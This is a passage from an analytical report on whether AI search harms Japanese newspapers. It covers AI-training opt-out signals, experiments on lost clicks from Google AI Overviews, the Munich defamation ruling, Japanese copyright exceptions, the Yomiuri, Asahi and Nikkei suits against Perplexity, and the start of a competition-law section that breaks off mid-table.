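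Publishers also have to write the new lines explicitly. An asterisk rule covering all crawlers does not count as a training preference, and no company was honouring the signal on 1 November, according to Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. Microsoft plans to start on 1 February 2027 and Google during 2027, while OpenAI has promised only to start in "the coming months". Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has begun work on it. The companies may still let their own controls or a contract with a publisher take precedence over the signal.

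The signal comes from a draft that Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF. The IETF's own working group on AI preferences, which began in January 2025, has been preparing a more general system. *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) proposes a "Content-Usage" line that a site could put in robots.txt or send with each page. The proposal was still a draft in August 2026.

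It matters to NSK which uses a newspaper could refuse with such a line. A draft IETF list from mid-2025 had a category called "AI Use" alongside training and search. According to the blogger astral100, only training and search remained by April 2026, and other categories were still under debate. The draft defined search as an application that directs users back to the source. AI Overviews show links, so Google could argue that they count as search. A newspaper that allowed search but refused training might then have permitted AI Overviews despite objecting to them.

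Giving AI answers their own category is technically simple, and Cloudflare already has a robots.txt signal with separate settings for search, for giving content to a model as input, and for training. Getting AI companies to act on it is harder. Google's software ignores robots.txt lines that it doesn't recognise, so a new line has no effect on Google until the company decides to support it.

Microsoft is going further than the common signal requires by introducing a control that lets publishers keep individual pages out of AI answers without affecting those pages' listing in Bing. Publishers can also let Microsoft's own services, such as its assistant Copilot, use a page while refusing it to the outside companies that Microsoft supplies. The new settings replace two older ones, NoArchive and NoCache, and publishers that rely on those have until 1 March 2027 to switch.

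## Does AI search harm news publishers and their readers?

AI search reduces visits to websites. Two randomised experiments in 2026 showed this for Google users in the United States, and one found fewer clicks to news sites in particular. The financial cost to Japanese newspapers is still small, because most of them earn very little online, but it could grow. It is harder to say whether readers are worse off.

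### Two experiments on Google users

Publishers complained about lost visits for two years without much proof that AI answers were the cause. This lack of proof hurt them in September 2025, when US judge Amit Mehta, who had earlier found that Google illegally monopolised search, refused to order the company to let publishers keep their content out of its AI products. No publisher had testified, and he wrote that there could be "no cure without evidence". *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) argues that this evidence now exists.

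Some of the evidence comes from an experiment by Stephanie Wang and four colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University. According to Lazuk's *Examining New Research* (2026), they changed what 1,100 people saw when using Google in their everyday browsing. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to pick out the most striking results afterwards. *Join the study*, a recruitment page from the two universities that appears to belong to this experiment, asked volunteers to install a browser extension for ten days and complete two surveys. It warned that the extension might alter Google Search.

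Dobler (2026), in *Studie*, describes a study in which one group used Google without its AI features and another used only AI Mode for a week. Removing the AI features raised the share of searches that led to a click on an outside site by 8.8 percentage points, while AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points. News sites, Reddit and Wikipedia were among those that lost clicks to AI Mode.

The 8.8-point figure is the better estimate of how much traffic websites lose to AI search now, since most people still see the ordinary results page with a summary on some searches. The 18.8-point figure is more like a forecast of what would happen if Google made AI Mode the default. It may be too high, because the participants had not chosen AI Mode and some turned to rival search engines such as Bing and DuckDuckGo, whose use rose by 11.2 points. Those engines may have sent websites some of the lost visits. The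 figure could also be too low, because people in AI Mode began fewer search sessions, which a rate per search doesn't capture.

A week gave the participants little time to change their habits. They were also American, and a browser extension probably missed most of what they did on their phones.

The other experiment tested AI Overviews alone. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, followed 1,065 American desktop Chrome users for two weeks in January and February 2026. For one group, a browser extension deleted each AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Participants generally did not work out what the extension was doing, so they are unlikely to have changed their behaviour to suit the researchers.

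On searches where Google had an Overview to show, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, while people whose extension hid it clicked on 0.61. The Overview therefore reduced these clicks by 38%, or by 39.8% in the revised figures the two researchers gave in ProMarket. On searches where Google had no Overview to show, the two groups clicked about equally often, as one would expect if the Overview caused the difference. The researchers later switched the groups, and Search Engine Journal reports that people who began seeing Overviews clicked less and people who stopped seeing them clicked more.

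Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches. At 0.23 lost clicks for each of those searches, that is roughly ten lost clicks per 100 searches, with or without an overview.

Google has argued that AI features lead people to ask more questions, which could make up for fewer clicks per question. Agarwal and Sen found no such increase in their two-week study. The websites lost visits, but clicks on advertisements in Google's search results did not change. Many of those websites also depend on advertising. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of 55,393 queries, found display advertisements on at least half of the pages that Overviews cited.

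The loss of clicks was greatest when the Overview appeared at the top of the page, and it fell mainly on the three highest ordinary results. As the only outlet with the engineers' findings, the regional paper with the bridge story would probably rank near the top, so it would have more clicks to lose than lower-ranked sites.

However, Agarwal and Sen did not report a separate result for news sites, and news searches may differ from other searches. They also assigned a third group to AI Mode, but so many people dropped out or bypassed the extension that the researchers treated that group's results as exploratory. If Wang and colleagues had similar dropout, their AI Mode figure would also be tentative.

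### Smaller and larger estimates

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) tracked visits from search engines to hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia articles through the American launch of AI Overviews, using data published by Wikipedia's parent foundation. Search visits fell by about 5%, according to Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*.

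The 38% loss and the Wikipedia figure measure different things. Agarwal and Sen's 38% covers only searches for which Google had an Overview to show. The Wikipedia figure is an average over all searches, including the many with no Overview, and it covers one unusual site. To estimate its own loss, a newspaper needs to know how often Overviews appear on the searches that bring it readers.

Publishers tend to quote much larger numbers. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* that DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition authority that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% in 2025. That figure is not much use as an estimate of the typical loss, because it describes the worst case and DMG had an interest in what the authority decided.

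The most widely quoted American figures come from the Pew Research Center, which tracked almost 70,000 Google searches by 900 adults in March 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% for pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

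However, Google, not Pew, decided who saw a summary, and it shows summaries on some kinds of search more than others. People who search for a newspaper by name nearly always click, while someone who asks how long a bridge will be closed might stop at the results page even without a summary, if a headline gives the date. If summaries appear mostly on questions like the one about the bridge, clicks will be rarer on pages with summaries even if the summaries themselves change nothing. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a paper on such panel data, makes no claim about cause for this reason. In the experiments, though, hiding summaries at random produced a difference of similar size, which suggests that the summaries do cause much of the gap.

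### Why falling traffic is weaker evidence

Figures that track traffic over time are even harder to interpret. The analytics company Similarweb estimated that search traffic to websites worldwide fell by about 15% in the year to June 2025, according to 9to5Google. AI Overviews spread during that year, but other changes may also have contributed to the fall.

PPC Land's *Wider ChatGPT search access cuts traditional search* describes a study of more than 45,000 American households, in which wider access to ChatGPT's search feature cut the use of traditional search by 9.4%. The effect grew to 17.0% after twenty weeks. A newspaper would see this shift to ChatGPT as a fall in visits from Google, even though Google's AI Overviews did not cause it. The newspaper would still be losing visits to AI search, but opting out of AI Overviews would not bring them back.

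Other readers have moved to social media and video. According to PPC Land's *News sites are dying* (2026), the Reuters Institute at Oxford surveyed nearly 100,000 people in 48 countries for its 2026 Digital News Report and found that social media and video networks were the main source of news in 30 of those countries, ahead of publishers' own sites and apps. Someone who gets the day's news from a video feed may never search for it. Readership also varies with the news. A national election or a major earthquake brings in readers who will be missing from the next year's figures. A change to Google's ranking system can also move a site up or down in search results overnight.

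An experiment avoids these problems because both groups are exposed to the same news and the same rival apps over the same weeks. A modest result from 1,065 people is therefore better evidence of cause than a steep change in a publisher's traffic. The experiments can't provide a figure for Japan, because neither included Japanese users and Japanese newspapers may depend on Google more or less than American sites do.

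### Google's reply

Google denies that its AI features are greatly reducing traffic to websites. When Pew published its figures in 2025, the company called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative. It said it sent billions of clicks to websites every day and had "not observed significant drops in aggregate web traffic", as quoted in PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. Google also disputes how the Wikipedia study measured visits.

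Google could be right about total clicks without contradicting the experiments. If people search more every year, total clicks can hold steady even as each search leads to fewer. The total also includes clicks to shops, forums and government offices, whose traffic may not change in the same way as newspapers'. The experiments compare today's clicks with what they would have been without AI summaries, and a steady total doesn't measure that difference.

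9to5Google notes that Google denied a "dramatic decline" in outbound clicks but would not share its data. That makes the claim harder to judge. Google now shows each website owner click figures, but these don't give a total for news sites or show how that total has changed since AI Overviews arrived.

Google's other argument, made by Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, is that AI Overviews mainly reduce "bounce clicks", visits in which the reader leaves almost at once. A newspaper would lose little if that were true, since a reader who stays for three seconds barely sees an advertisement and won't subscribe. Google has not released data for this claim either, according to Search Engine Journal, and Agarwal and Sen's experiment counts against it. If Overviews had removed mostly worthless visits, the extra visits made by people who no longer saw Overviews should have been worse than average,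 but they weren't.

### What lost visits cost a Japanese newspaper

Printed papers still pay for most Japanese journalism. Digital advertising made up only about 1.5% of newspaper companies' total sales in 2024. Even if AI search had eliminated all of it, the industry would have lost less revenue than it loses in a bad year for print.

A hypothetical regional newspaper with revenue of 20 billion yen a year would earn 496 million yen of it online, at the 2.48% average digital share for general newspapers. Suppose 40% of visits to its website come from search, AI answers remove 30% of those, and digital income falls in proportion to visits. The newspaper would lose 12% of its visits and about 60 million yen a year, or 0.3% of its total revenue.

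The estimated 60 million yen loss from AI search would pay several reporters. But if half of the company's revenue comes from selling printed papers, and those sales fall by 3.0% in a year, as they did across the industry in fiscal 2024, it loses 300 million yen from print, five times as much. The estimate for AI search is probably also too high, because existing digital subscribers don't stop paying when fewer new readers arrive from Google.

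The loss looks more serious over ten years. If the paper's print sales keep falling by 3% a year, they will bring in about 2.6 billion yen a year less by the end of the decade. The company hopes to replace as much of this as it can with digital income. Search is one way new readers find the paper, and some of them return and eventually subscribe. Suppose digital income would have grown by 15% a year, but grows by 8% with fewer new readers.

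| Illustrative growth in digital income | Digital income after ten years | Share of the lost print income that the growth replaces |
|---|---|---|
| 15% a year | 2.0 billion yen | 58% |
| 8% a year | 1.1 billion yen | 22% |

By then the slower growth costs the paper more than 900 million yen a year, about fifteen times the immediate loss, so NSK's warning that papers will have to cut coverage could still come true. But the growth rates are invented, and neither experiment measured subscriptions. A paper whose digital income wasn't going to grow much has less to lose, while the average understates the risk to one that already has many online subscribers.

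### Are readers better off?

If AI answers benefited readers, that could justify some loss to publishers. When Agarwal and Sen surveyed their participants at the end of the two weeks, those who had gone without AI Overviews said they were just as satisfied with their searches as the others and found information just as easily.

The headline of Radsch's article goes further and claims that Overviews give users "nothing", which is too strong. People who saw an Overview clicked less, presumably because many already had what they wanted, and a commuter who learns the bridge's reopening date without opening a newspaper's site has saved a little time. A general satisfaction question asked two weeks later could easily miss that benefit. Still, if the benefit were large, people would probably notice when it was gone.

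AI Mode did worse in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, lowering participants' trust in what they found, their satisfaction and their sense of control over the search. Some complained that it offered too few sources or made it hard to reach a particular website. These participants had no choice about using it, which probably made them less patient. But in a survey publicised by Ben Bajarin, head of the research firm Creative Strategies, 66% of respondents found AI Mode more helpful than traditional search, according to 9to5Google.

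AI search may also harm readers in ways they don't notice. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) compared AI and traditional results among 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025. The AI answers varied less in every category of information and cited significantly fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones. This doesn't show that AI answers contain more errors, since a poor site can be accurate and a language model can misread a good one. But adding references made people trust AI answers more, so readers may take a list of links as a sign of quality even when the links are worse than those from an ordinary search.

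AI search can have different effects when a newspaper runs it. The Washington Post tested an AI search feature on its own website in October and November 2024, before its public launch. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses the results for 37,561 readers. The control group saw ordinary search results, while the others also saw an AI answer above them, with links to up to five articles. The AI answers increased the amount of information readers took in and the amount they had in common, and spread their attention across more of the news.

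The Post ran this experiment itself, on a product it was about to launch, and the researchers relied on its word that it had assigned readers to the groups independently of their characteristics. The groups differed slightly before the test began, but adjusting for this barely changed the results. A more serious limitation is that the results may not apply to Google. The Post's answers drew only on its own articles, so readers who clicked on a source stayed with the paper. These readers had also come to a news site to search for news. The experiment is therefore better evidence about services such as Nikkei's ASK! NIKKEI than about AI Overviews.

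### False answers and the Munich ruling

NSK has complained about inaccurate AI answers since 2024. Google replies that the "overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews are accurate. That may well be true, but there could still be a great many false ones, because Google says more than two billion people encounter Overviews. As an illustration with invented rates, if each of them read one Overview a month and one in a thousand contained a serious mistake, two million people a month would read something wrong. Few of them would find out from the source, since the panel data show that people very rarely click on the links inside an Overview.

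Google's AI Overviews wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams and operating under changing names. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I held Google directly liable and granted an interim injunction (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The injunction forbids Google to repeat specific false claims about two companies in the same Munich media group, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*.

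The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court treated the Overview as Google's own statement and rejected Google's argument that users were responsible for checking the results. The click data support the court on this point, because a duty to check means little in practice if hardly anyone opens the sources.

The court also held that German law's protection for a person's opinions does not cover statements in an Overview, because an algorithm produced them. Google maintains that Overviews reflect information already on the web. According to Security Management, the company said that the decision was not yet final and that it would appeal.

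The Munich ruling does not bind courts in Japan, and its reasoning would help newspapers and their readers only with some kinds of error. The two companies could sue because the false claims were about them and damaged their reputations. If an AI Overview gave the bridge's reopening as eight weeks away instead of eight months, the error would defame nobody. Commuters would be misinformed, and the newspaper named beside the wrong date might be blamed, but neither could rely on the court's reasoning.

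## Does AI search break Japanese copyright law?

Some AI search answers probably infringe copyright in Japan, depending mainly on how much of an article's wording they reuse. No Japanese court appears to have ruled on an AI search service yet, and three newspapers' suits against Perplexity remain undecided. Lawyers therefore rely on the statute and a non-binding government document from 2024.

### What copyright protects in a news story

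Copyright protects the way a journalist writes a story but not the facts in it. Anyone may repeat those facts, even if a reporter spent weeks uncovering them. The Copyright Act also excludes brief news items that only convey facts. 成原 concludes that an AI service does not generally infringe copyright by producing text that shares only facts with news articles, though publishers might still protect those facts through contracts, technical barriers or tort law.

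Copyright therefore does not cover much of what NSK calls free riding. When a commuter gets the date from an AI answer, the newspaper loses a visit, but the service may not have taken anything that copyright protects.

If the service reuses the newspaper's wording, the newspaper has to show that the answer is similar to its article and was based on it, according to October 2023 slides from the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which handles copyright policy. The second requirement, called reliance, means that someone who writes the same sentence independently has not infringed. Even a similar answer based on the article is lawful if one of the Act's exceptions covers it.

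### Three exceptions

Japan's parliament added Articles 30-4 and 47-5 to the Act in 2018, and both took effect on 1 January 2019.

Article 30-4 lets anyone use a work, as far as necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or to let others enjoy them. "Enjoy" covers reading, watching or listening to a work to satisfy an intellectual or emotional need, so reading an article about bridge maintenance counts even if the reader finds it dull. Copying a painting to test a new camera is a use without enjoyment. Article 30-4 itself lists computer analysis as such a use, which is why developers can usually train models on newspaper articles without permission.

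The exception does not apply if even one of the user's purposes is enjoyment. It also does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, considering the type of work and how it is used.

Article 47-5 allows services that search for or analyse information by computer to show parts of other people's works along with the results, as an ordinary search engine does with a snippet. The use must be incidental to the search or analysis. It must also be minor, judged by factors such as the share of the work shown, the amount shown and the precision of the display. The article's second paragraph allows the copying needed to prepare such a service, for example to build an index.

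Article 32 permits quotation from published works if it follows fair practice and goes no further than its purpose justifies. Courts have traditionally expected the quoted words to be clearly separate from the quoter's own and subordinate to them. An AI answer made almost entirely of other people's sentences fits this test poorly, because it has little text of its own for the quotations to support.

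### The government's view of retrieval

A subcommittee of the agency's advisory council set out its views on AI and copyright on 15 March 2024. It dealt separately with retrieval-augmented generation, the technique behind AI search.

The subcommittee first considered the copies of news articles that a service makes for its database. Article 30-4 may cover this copying if the service doesn't aim to output the articles' creative expression. It does not apply if the service aims to output some or all of that expression, because the service is then letting its users enjoy the articles.

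Copyright Agency's *Japan Copyright Office on AI and Copyright* quotes an English version of the guidance that lists collecting works as input for retrieval among the uses outside Article 30-4, without mentioning the purpose of collecting them. A foreign developer who read only that line could wrongly conclude that the article never covers retrieval.

The subcommittee said that courts should judge a service's purpose by the circumstances as well as by the company's stated intention. On training, it added that a few outputs resembling the training material don't normally prove an improper purpose, but that very frequent ones could help to prove it. Some members thought that effective measures against infringing output would count in a developer's favour. A court could reasonably apply the same tests to AI search. A service that limits itself to short statements of fact would then have a better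 claim to the Article 30-4 exception than one that regularly rewrites whole articles.

A service that can't rely on Article 30-4 may still qualify for Article 47-5, both for its answers and for the database behind them. But the subcommittee warned that this exception doesn't cover a service whose main purpose is to provide other people's creative expression. If an answer goes beyond minor use, the service generally needs the copyright owner's permission.

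NSK argued in its July 2024 statement, which 成原 quotes, that many answers are far too long to count as minor use. 成原 thinks each answer needs to be judged separately. He also cites the copyright scholar 前田, who accepts that a use can be incidental when an answer reproduces part of the source as a quotation would but differs from it as a whole. Such cases are apparently limited.

Later official guidance has kept to this framework. In May 2024 the government's panel on intellectual property in the AI era issued an interim report, which has no legal force. On 31 July 2024 the agency's copyright division published a checklist of ways to reduce legal risk, arranged by the reader's role, such as developer or rights holder. The Principle Code of August 2026 covers transparency and protective measures and did not amend the Copyright Act.

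### One article, three answers

Suppose the bridge story is ten paragraphs long, is available only to subscribers, and includes this passage:

Salt wind off the bay has worked its way into the cables every winter for thirty years. They look freshly painted from the road, but engineers found wires inside that they could snap by hand.

In the first answer, an AI search service tells the commuter that the bridge will close for eight months because its cables have corroded, and links to the newspaper. The answer almost certainly doesn't infringe copyright, because it contains only facts. The link is useful to the newspaper but doesn't affect whether the answer infringes.

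The service also copied the whole article into its database before writing a sentence about it, and that copy raises a separate legal question. Article 30-4 may cover the copy if the service is generally meant to give people facts, but it may not if the service often outputs the wording of articles, even though this answer is harmless. In that case, the service would have to rely on Article 47-5's permission for preparatory copying.

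In the second answer, the service reduces the ten paragraphs to four but follows the reporter's text closely. It writes that salty wind has crept into the cables each winter for three decades, that the cables look newly painted from the road, and that some of the wires inside break in an engineer's hand. Almost every word is different, but the images, the contrast and the order are the reporter's. Copyright can cover a rewritten text if readers can still recognise the creative expression of the original.

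A lawyer for the service could argue that the salt, the paint and the weak wires are all facts. That argument is reasonable for each one alone but less convincing for the whole sequence. Article 47-5 would be hard to use because the paraphrase is the entire answer, so it isn't incidental to anything else. The quotation exception doesn't fit well either, because the answer doesn't mark where the newspaper's material begins or ends. This answer probably needs permission, but it is the one courts might disagree about.

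The third answer probably infringes copyright. It reproduces six of the ten paragraphs with a few words changed, which is too much to count as minor use. The six paragraphs also make up too much of the answer to be a subordinate quotation, even with the newspaper's name beside them. If the service built its database to produce answers like this, Article 30-4 wouldn't cover the stored copy either.

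The answer would infringe copyright even if the story were free to read. But the paywall strengthens the newspaper's case, because the answer gives commuters what the newspaper sells for free. Depending on how the service got past the paywall, it might also have violated the newspaper's terms of use or broken other laws.

### What a refusal means now

The subcommittee concluded that a publisher can't exclude its works from Article 30-4 simply by objecting, because the exception exists to let people use works without permission.

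A refusal in robots.txt can still matter indirectly, through the rule about unreasonable prejudice. The subcommittee asked whether the use competes with the owner's market for the work or blocks a future way of selling it. Its main example was a database sold for computer analysis. If a newspaper sells its archive in that form, a developer who copies the database without paying deprives the newspaper of a sale. A developer who avoids the fee by collecting the articles from the newspaper's public pages may do the same.

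The newspaper doesn't need to be selling such a database yet. If it blocks AI crawlers and has licensed its archive for analysis before, a court could infer that it plans to sell a database containing the new articles. A developer who gets around the block and collects those articles in bulk may then fall outside Article 30-4. Blocking several of the main AI crawlers can support the inference, even if the newspaper doesn't block them all.

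The subcommittee disagreed even about this limited rule, and its footnotes record several objections. One was that evading a block doesn't necessarily damage future sales of a database. Another was that any damage would be to the database as a whole, not to its individual articles. On that view, a regional newspaper that has never sold a database would get very little protection from its robots.txt file under Article 30-4.

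Members also disagreed about whether Article 30-4 guards against the harm done when AI output replaces an author's work without copying its expression. Most thought it did not, but some thought it might. The minority view would help newspapers, whose readers often want the facts. 成原 compares this view with a June 2025 US ruling in a case that authors brought against Meta. The judge suggested that a model able to give accurate information about current events might greatly harm the market for print news. Meta won because the authors had not proved such harm to the market for their books.

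All of this concerns Article 30-4, and the subcommittee was thinking mainly of training. Refusals may have more force under Article 47-5, which protects only operators that meet standards set by cabinet order. For web search, those standards include respecting a refusal made through robots.txt. But the subcommittee thought AI answers might come under either the article's search clause or its analysis clause, so a service that ignored a refusal could try to rely on the analysis clause.

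NSK takes a firmer position than the subcommittee did. On 21 April 2026 it told the panel that a service that evades robots.txt may be infringing copyright, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's minutes. In June 2025 it had said more cautiously that ignoring refusals could be infringement if it unreasonably prejudiced the copyright owner, Asia News Network reported. That earlier position is closer to the 2024 document.

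### The suits against Perplexity

The Yomiuri sued Perplexity in the Tokyo District Court on 7 August 2025. It is the first copyright case by a major Japanese news publisher against an AI company, according to aspenmayer's *Yomiuri Shimbun Sues AI Startup Perplexity for Copyright Infringement*. The Yomiuri's Tokyo, Osaka and western Japan companies allege that Perplexity copied articles from the paper's website and sent users answers resembling them. They want the court to stop the copying, order the deletion of the copies and award damages, 成原 reports. They are seeking about 2.1 billion yen, according to the OECD's *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement* (2026).

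The Asahi and Nikkei filed a joint suit in the same court on 26 August. They are seeking an injunction and 2.2 billion yen (about 15 million dollars) each (Bloomberg Law, *Top Japan News Outlets Sue Perplexity for Copyright Breach*, 2025). They allege that Perplexity has stored and reproduced their articles since at least June 2024 (Werner, *Nikkei and Asahi Sue Perplexity AI in Japan Over Copyright*, 2025). They also say that it ignored their robots.txt files and attributed inaccurate summaries to them (Hogan Lovells, *Asahi Shimbun Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc*).

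The three claims total 6.5 billion yen, or roughly 44 million dollars. Fortune (2025) described Perplexity as an 18-billion-dollar company, so losing all three would cost it about a quarter of one per cent of its value. An injunction could affect Perplexity more, because it might have to remove the newspapers' articles from its system and change how it answers questions about Japanese news.

The claim about false attribution doesn't depend on copyright. The Asahi and Nikkei argue that Perplexity breaks the Unfair Competition Prevention Act by showing their names beside false statements, which damages their reputations. If they win, a newspaper could have a remedy when an AI answer misstates a fact, such as changing eight months to eight weeks, and names the newspaper as the source. But the provision they are using covers false statements that harm a competitor's business reputation, so they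 will have to persuade the court that an AI search company competes with newspapers and that an error about the subject of an article can count as a false statement about the newspaper.

Perplexity disputes the claims, according to OECD's *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use* (2026). Its responses to other accusations suggest how it may defend itself. When Cloudflare accused it in August 2025 of evading blocks on crawlers, it replied that overriding them was acceptable if a user's query had triggered the visit, according to Briefly's *Asahi, Nikkei sue Perplexity AI for copyright infringement*. Similarly, in February 2026 it told an American court hearing suits by The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune that infringing answers result from what users type, not from its own voluntary conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago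 Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026).

That argument may be weaker in Japan. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that a company running a television recording service could be the one making the copies, even though its customers chose the programmes. An AI search service has at least as much control. The commuter asked only when the bridge would reopen, while the service decides which pages to collect, which passages to retrieve and how closely the answer may follow them.

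Neither Japanese suit appears to have reached judgment by December 2026. In May, the OECD's incident monitor described the litigation as continuing, and Hogan Lovells lists the Asahi and Nikkei case as ongoing.

Other news organisations have protested without suing. On 1 December 2025 the Mainichi, the Sankei and Kyodo sent Perplexity letters of protest, and 48 newspapers that belong to Kyodo issued a protest statement, according to NSK's slides. The letters don't oblige Perplexity to do anything, but they could matter in a later suit because Perplexity couldn't easily claim that it didn't know the publishers objected.

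### Why infringement is hard to prove

Publishers can't see most of the answers that use their articles, because AI search services write a separate answer for each user. A newspaper can ask a service questions itself and save the answers, but the company running it can object that ordinary users don't ask such questions. Perplexity has made this objection in the United States, calling the publishers' queries "highly atypical, litigation-driven" behaviour. Such tests can show that the service is able to reproduce an article, but not how often it does so for ordinary users, and that frequency affects damages.

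Reliance should be easier to prove in AI search than in a dispute over training. Tamura, a panel member, said that Japanese courts generally infer reliance when two works are more alike than they need to be, and leave it to the defendant to prove independent creation. If an AI answer repeats the reporter's line about snapping wires by hand and links to the story, that defense is unlikely to succeed.

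The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, told the panel that nobody can trace an AI output back to one web address, because a model doesn't store its training data. This argument is much weaker for retrieval, because a search system has to choose particular documents before it writes, and its operator can record them. The BSA also wanted infringement judged mainly from the output. Okumura, another panel member, agreed that the output is central but said a court sometimes can't decide whether it infringes without knowing what went in.

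In US lawsuits, the evidence of copying depends heavily on what each side counts. OpenAI found 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers suing it counted 10.8 million articles taken, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. Both figures could be right, since OpenAI counted reproductions in its output and the publishers counted articles collected.

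久遠 (2026) reports in *マイクロソフト、Copilotログ820万件で記事再現は限定的と主張 ニューヨーク・タイムズ訴訟で反論* that Microsoft analysed 8.2 million logs from its Copilot assistant. Microsoft found 59,545 responses that shared at least 16 words with news content, or about one for every 138 logs. It found only 51 substantial overlaps with works by the Center for Investigative Reporting, one of the plaintiffs. The New York Times disputes Microsoft's account.

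A shared run of 16 words isn't necessarily infringement, because it could be an official's statement or a standard phrase. A close paraphrase can infringe without sharing any long run of words, so a count of matching text would miss the second bridge answer. The figures also cover only two American assistants, so they are weak evidence about Perplexity in Japan. An outsider could not have counted any of these responses, which is why publishers want access to the companies' records.

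Publishers also have to show that Japanese law governs what the company did. Another panel member, Ueno, noted that the 2024 document interprets only Japanese law, which may not apply to training done abroad. An AI search company could make the same argument about its crawling and its database if both are overseas. Sending an answer to a reader in Japan is much more closely tied to Japan, which gives publishers another reason to base their cases on answers.

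### What a duty to respect refusals would change

At present, a newspaper usually has to show that an AI answer took too much of its expression, or that collecting its articles damaged a market for them. If parliament created the legal duty that NSK wants, the newspaper could rely on its refusal alone. The first bridge answer, for example, contains only facts, so it is probably lawful today. Under the new duty, the service would break the law by fetching the article after a refusal, however little of it the answer used.

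This would give newspapers some control over facts they have spent money to find. They wouldn't own those facts, so an AI service could still take the same facts from a rival publisher's page.

The newspaper could also prove its case more easily. It could save its robots.txt file and server records to show that a named crawler took the story after a refusal, without having to compare texts or argue about minor use. But server records wouldn't help much against disguised crawlers or services that buy articles from scraping companies. A duty that covered only a company's own crawlers would give the company a reason to buy more data from others.

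成原 suggests a narrower reform, under which a developer that bypasses a technical measure to copy a work would lose the protection of Article 30-4. 成原 thinks this would make the law more predictable for both developers and publishers. But it would change less for AI search than NSK's proposal would, because services that output an article's expression already can't use Article 30-4. They could still rely on Article 47-5 unless parliament changed that too.

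Parliament would also have to decide what counts as a refusal. The subcommittee left open whether robots.txt is a technical protection measure of the kind the Copyright Act already recognises. Google's new control for AI answers is a setting in Search Console. If the duty covered only robots.txt, honouring that setting would remain voluntary for Google.

The European Union already gives publishers a stronger right of refusal, at least for training. Its 2019 copyright directive has an exception that lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, which broadly means computer analysis. Copyright owners can opt out, and for online material they should do so in a machine-readable way. Commercial developers then can't rely on the exception to copy those works. In Japan, the same refusal is only evidence about the newspaper's market.

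A voluntary EU code of practice followed in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and to take proportionate technical steps against output that reproduces protected training material. 成原 notes that many of the main AI developers have signed. But the EU rule was written for mining, and it is less clear that fetching one article to answer one question counts as mining. If Japan copied the rule without mentioning AI answers, newspapers could win the right to refuse training and still have to argue about whether that right covers AI search.

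### The case for keeping the exceptions

Defenders of Article 30-4 value its predictability. American developers rely on fair use, which courts assess case by case by weighing several factors, while Japanese developers can see from the statute that computer analysis is normally allowed. The scholar Ueno (上野) called Japan a "machine learning paradise" because of the article. The BSA warned the panel that developers will go where the rules are clear, and that new burdens in Japan would lead them to train more on English and Chinese and less on Japanese.

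Asking permission for everything would also be very expensive. A training collection can contain work by millions of people, most of whom no developer could find, and 成原 thinks the cost of dealing with them all would make AI development difficult. Article 30-4 also protects the development of image recognition and the study of how software works, so a carelessly drafted amendment could restrict people who have nothing to do with news.

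新経済連盟 (2024), a business association, told the government that most AI developers already respect robots.txt when they collect training data. If so, a legal duty to do so would change little for them and would mainly affect the companies that don't. 新経済連盟 could still object that a voluntary practice is easier to adapt than a statute. It had an interest in the outcome, and it gave its opinion before the disputes over AI search in Japan had reached court.

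These arguments are strongest for training. An AI search service retrieves a few pages from sites it can identify, so it doesn't need to find millions of unknown authors, and it can check whether those sites have refused permission. The argument from predictability could even support a duty to respect refusals, since a clear rule would be easier to follow than the present tests of purpose and minor use.

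A duty limited to AI search would still have a drawback for the public. The only newspaper with the bridge story could keep its findings out of every AI answer, and commuters who rely on those services might not learn of the closure until another outlet reported it. Parliament could reduce this problem by letting AI services give short statements of fact, but the first bridge answer would then be lawful again, and NSK would lose much of what it is asking for.

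## Is it an abuse of market power for Google to tie AI answers to ordinary search?

Tying AI answers to ordinary search may have been an abuse of Google's market power in Japan until 31 August 2026, but the JFTC, the country's competition authority, has not ruled on it. For the two years before that date, a newspaper could keep its articles out of Google's AI answers only by leaving ordinary search or accepting a worse listing. Google now lets newspapers opt out of AI answers separately, which weakens NSK's case but does not settle the question of payment.

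Competition law could help newspapers where copyright doesn't. A competition claim can succeed even if the AI answer contains only facts, because it depends on how Google obtained the article and not, as a copyright claim does, on how much of the reporter's wording ends up in the answer.

### The choice newspapers had

NSK argues that newspapers never really agreed to supply Google's AI answers, because they could not realistically refuse. Suppose a regional newspaper's website would get a million visits a month without AI answers, 400,000 of them from Google. These figures are invented.

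| The newspaper's choice before the new control | Visits from Google | Other visits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in ordinary search and AI answers | 280,000 | 600,000 | 880,000 |
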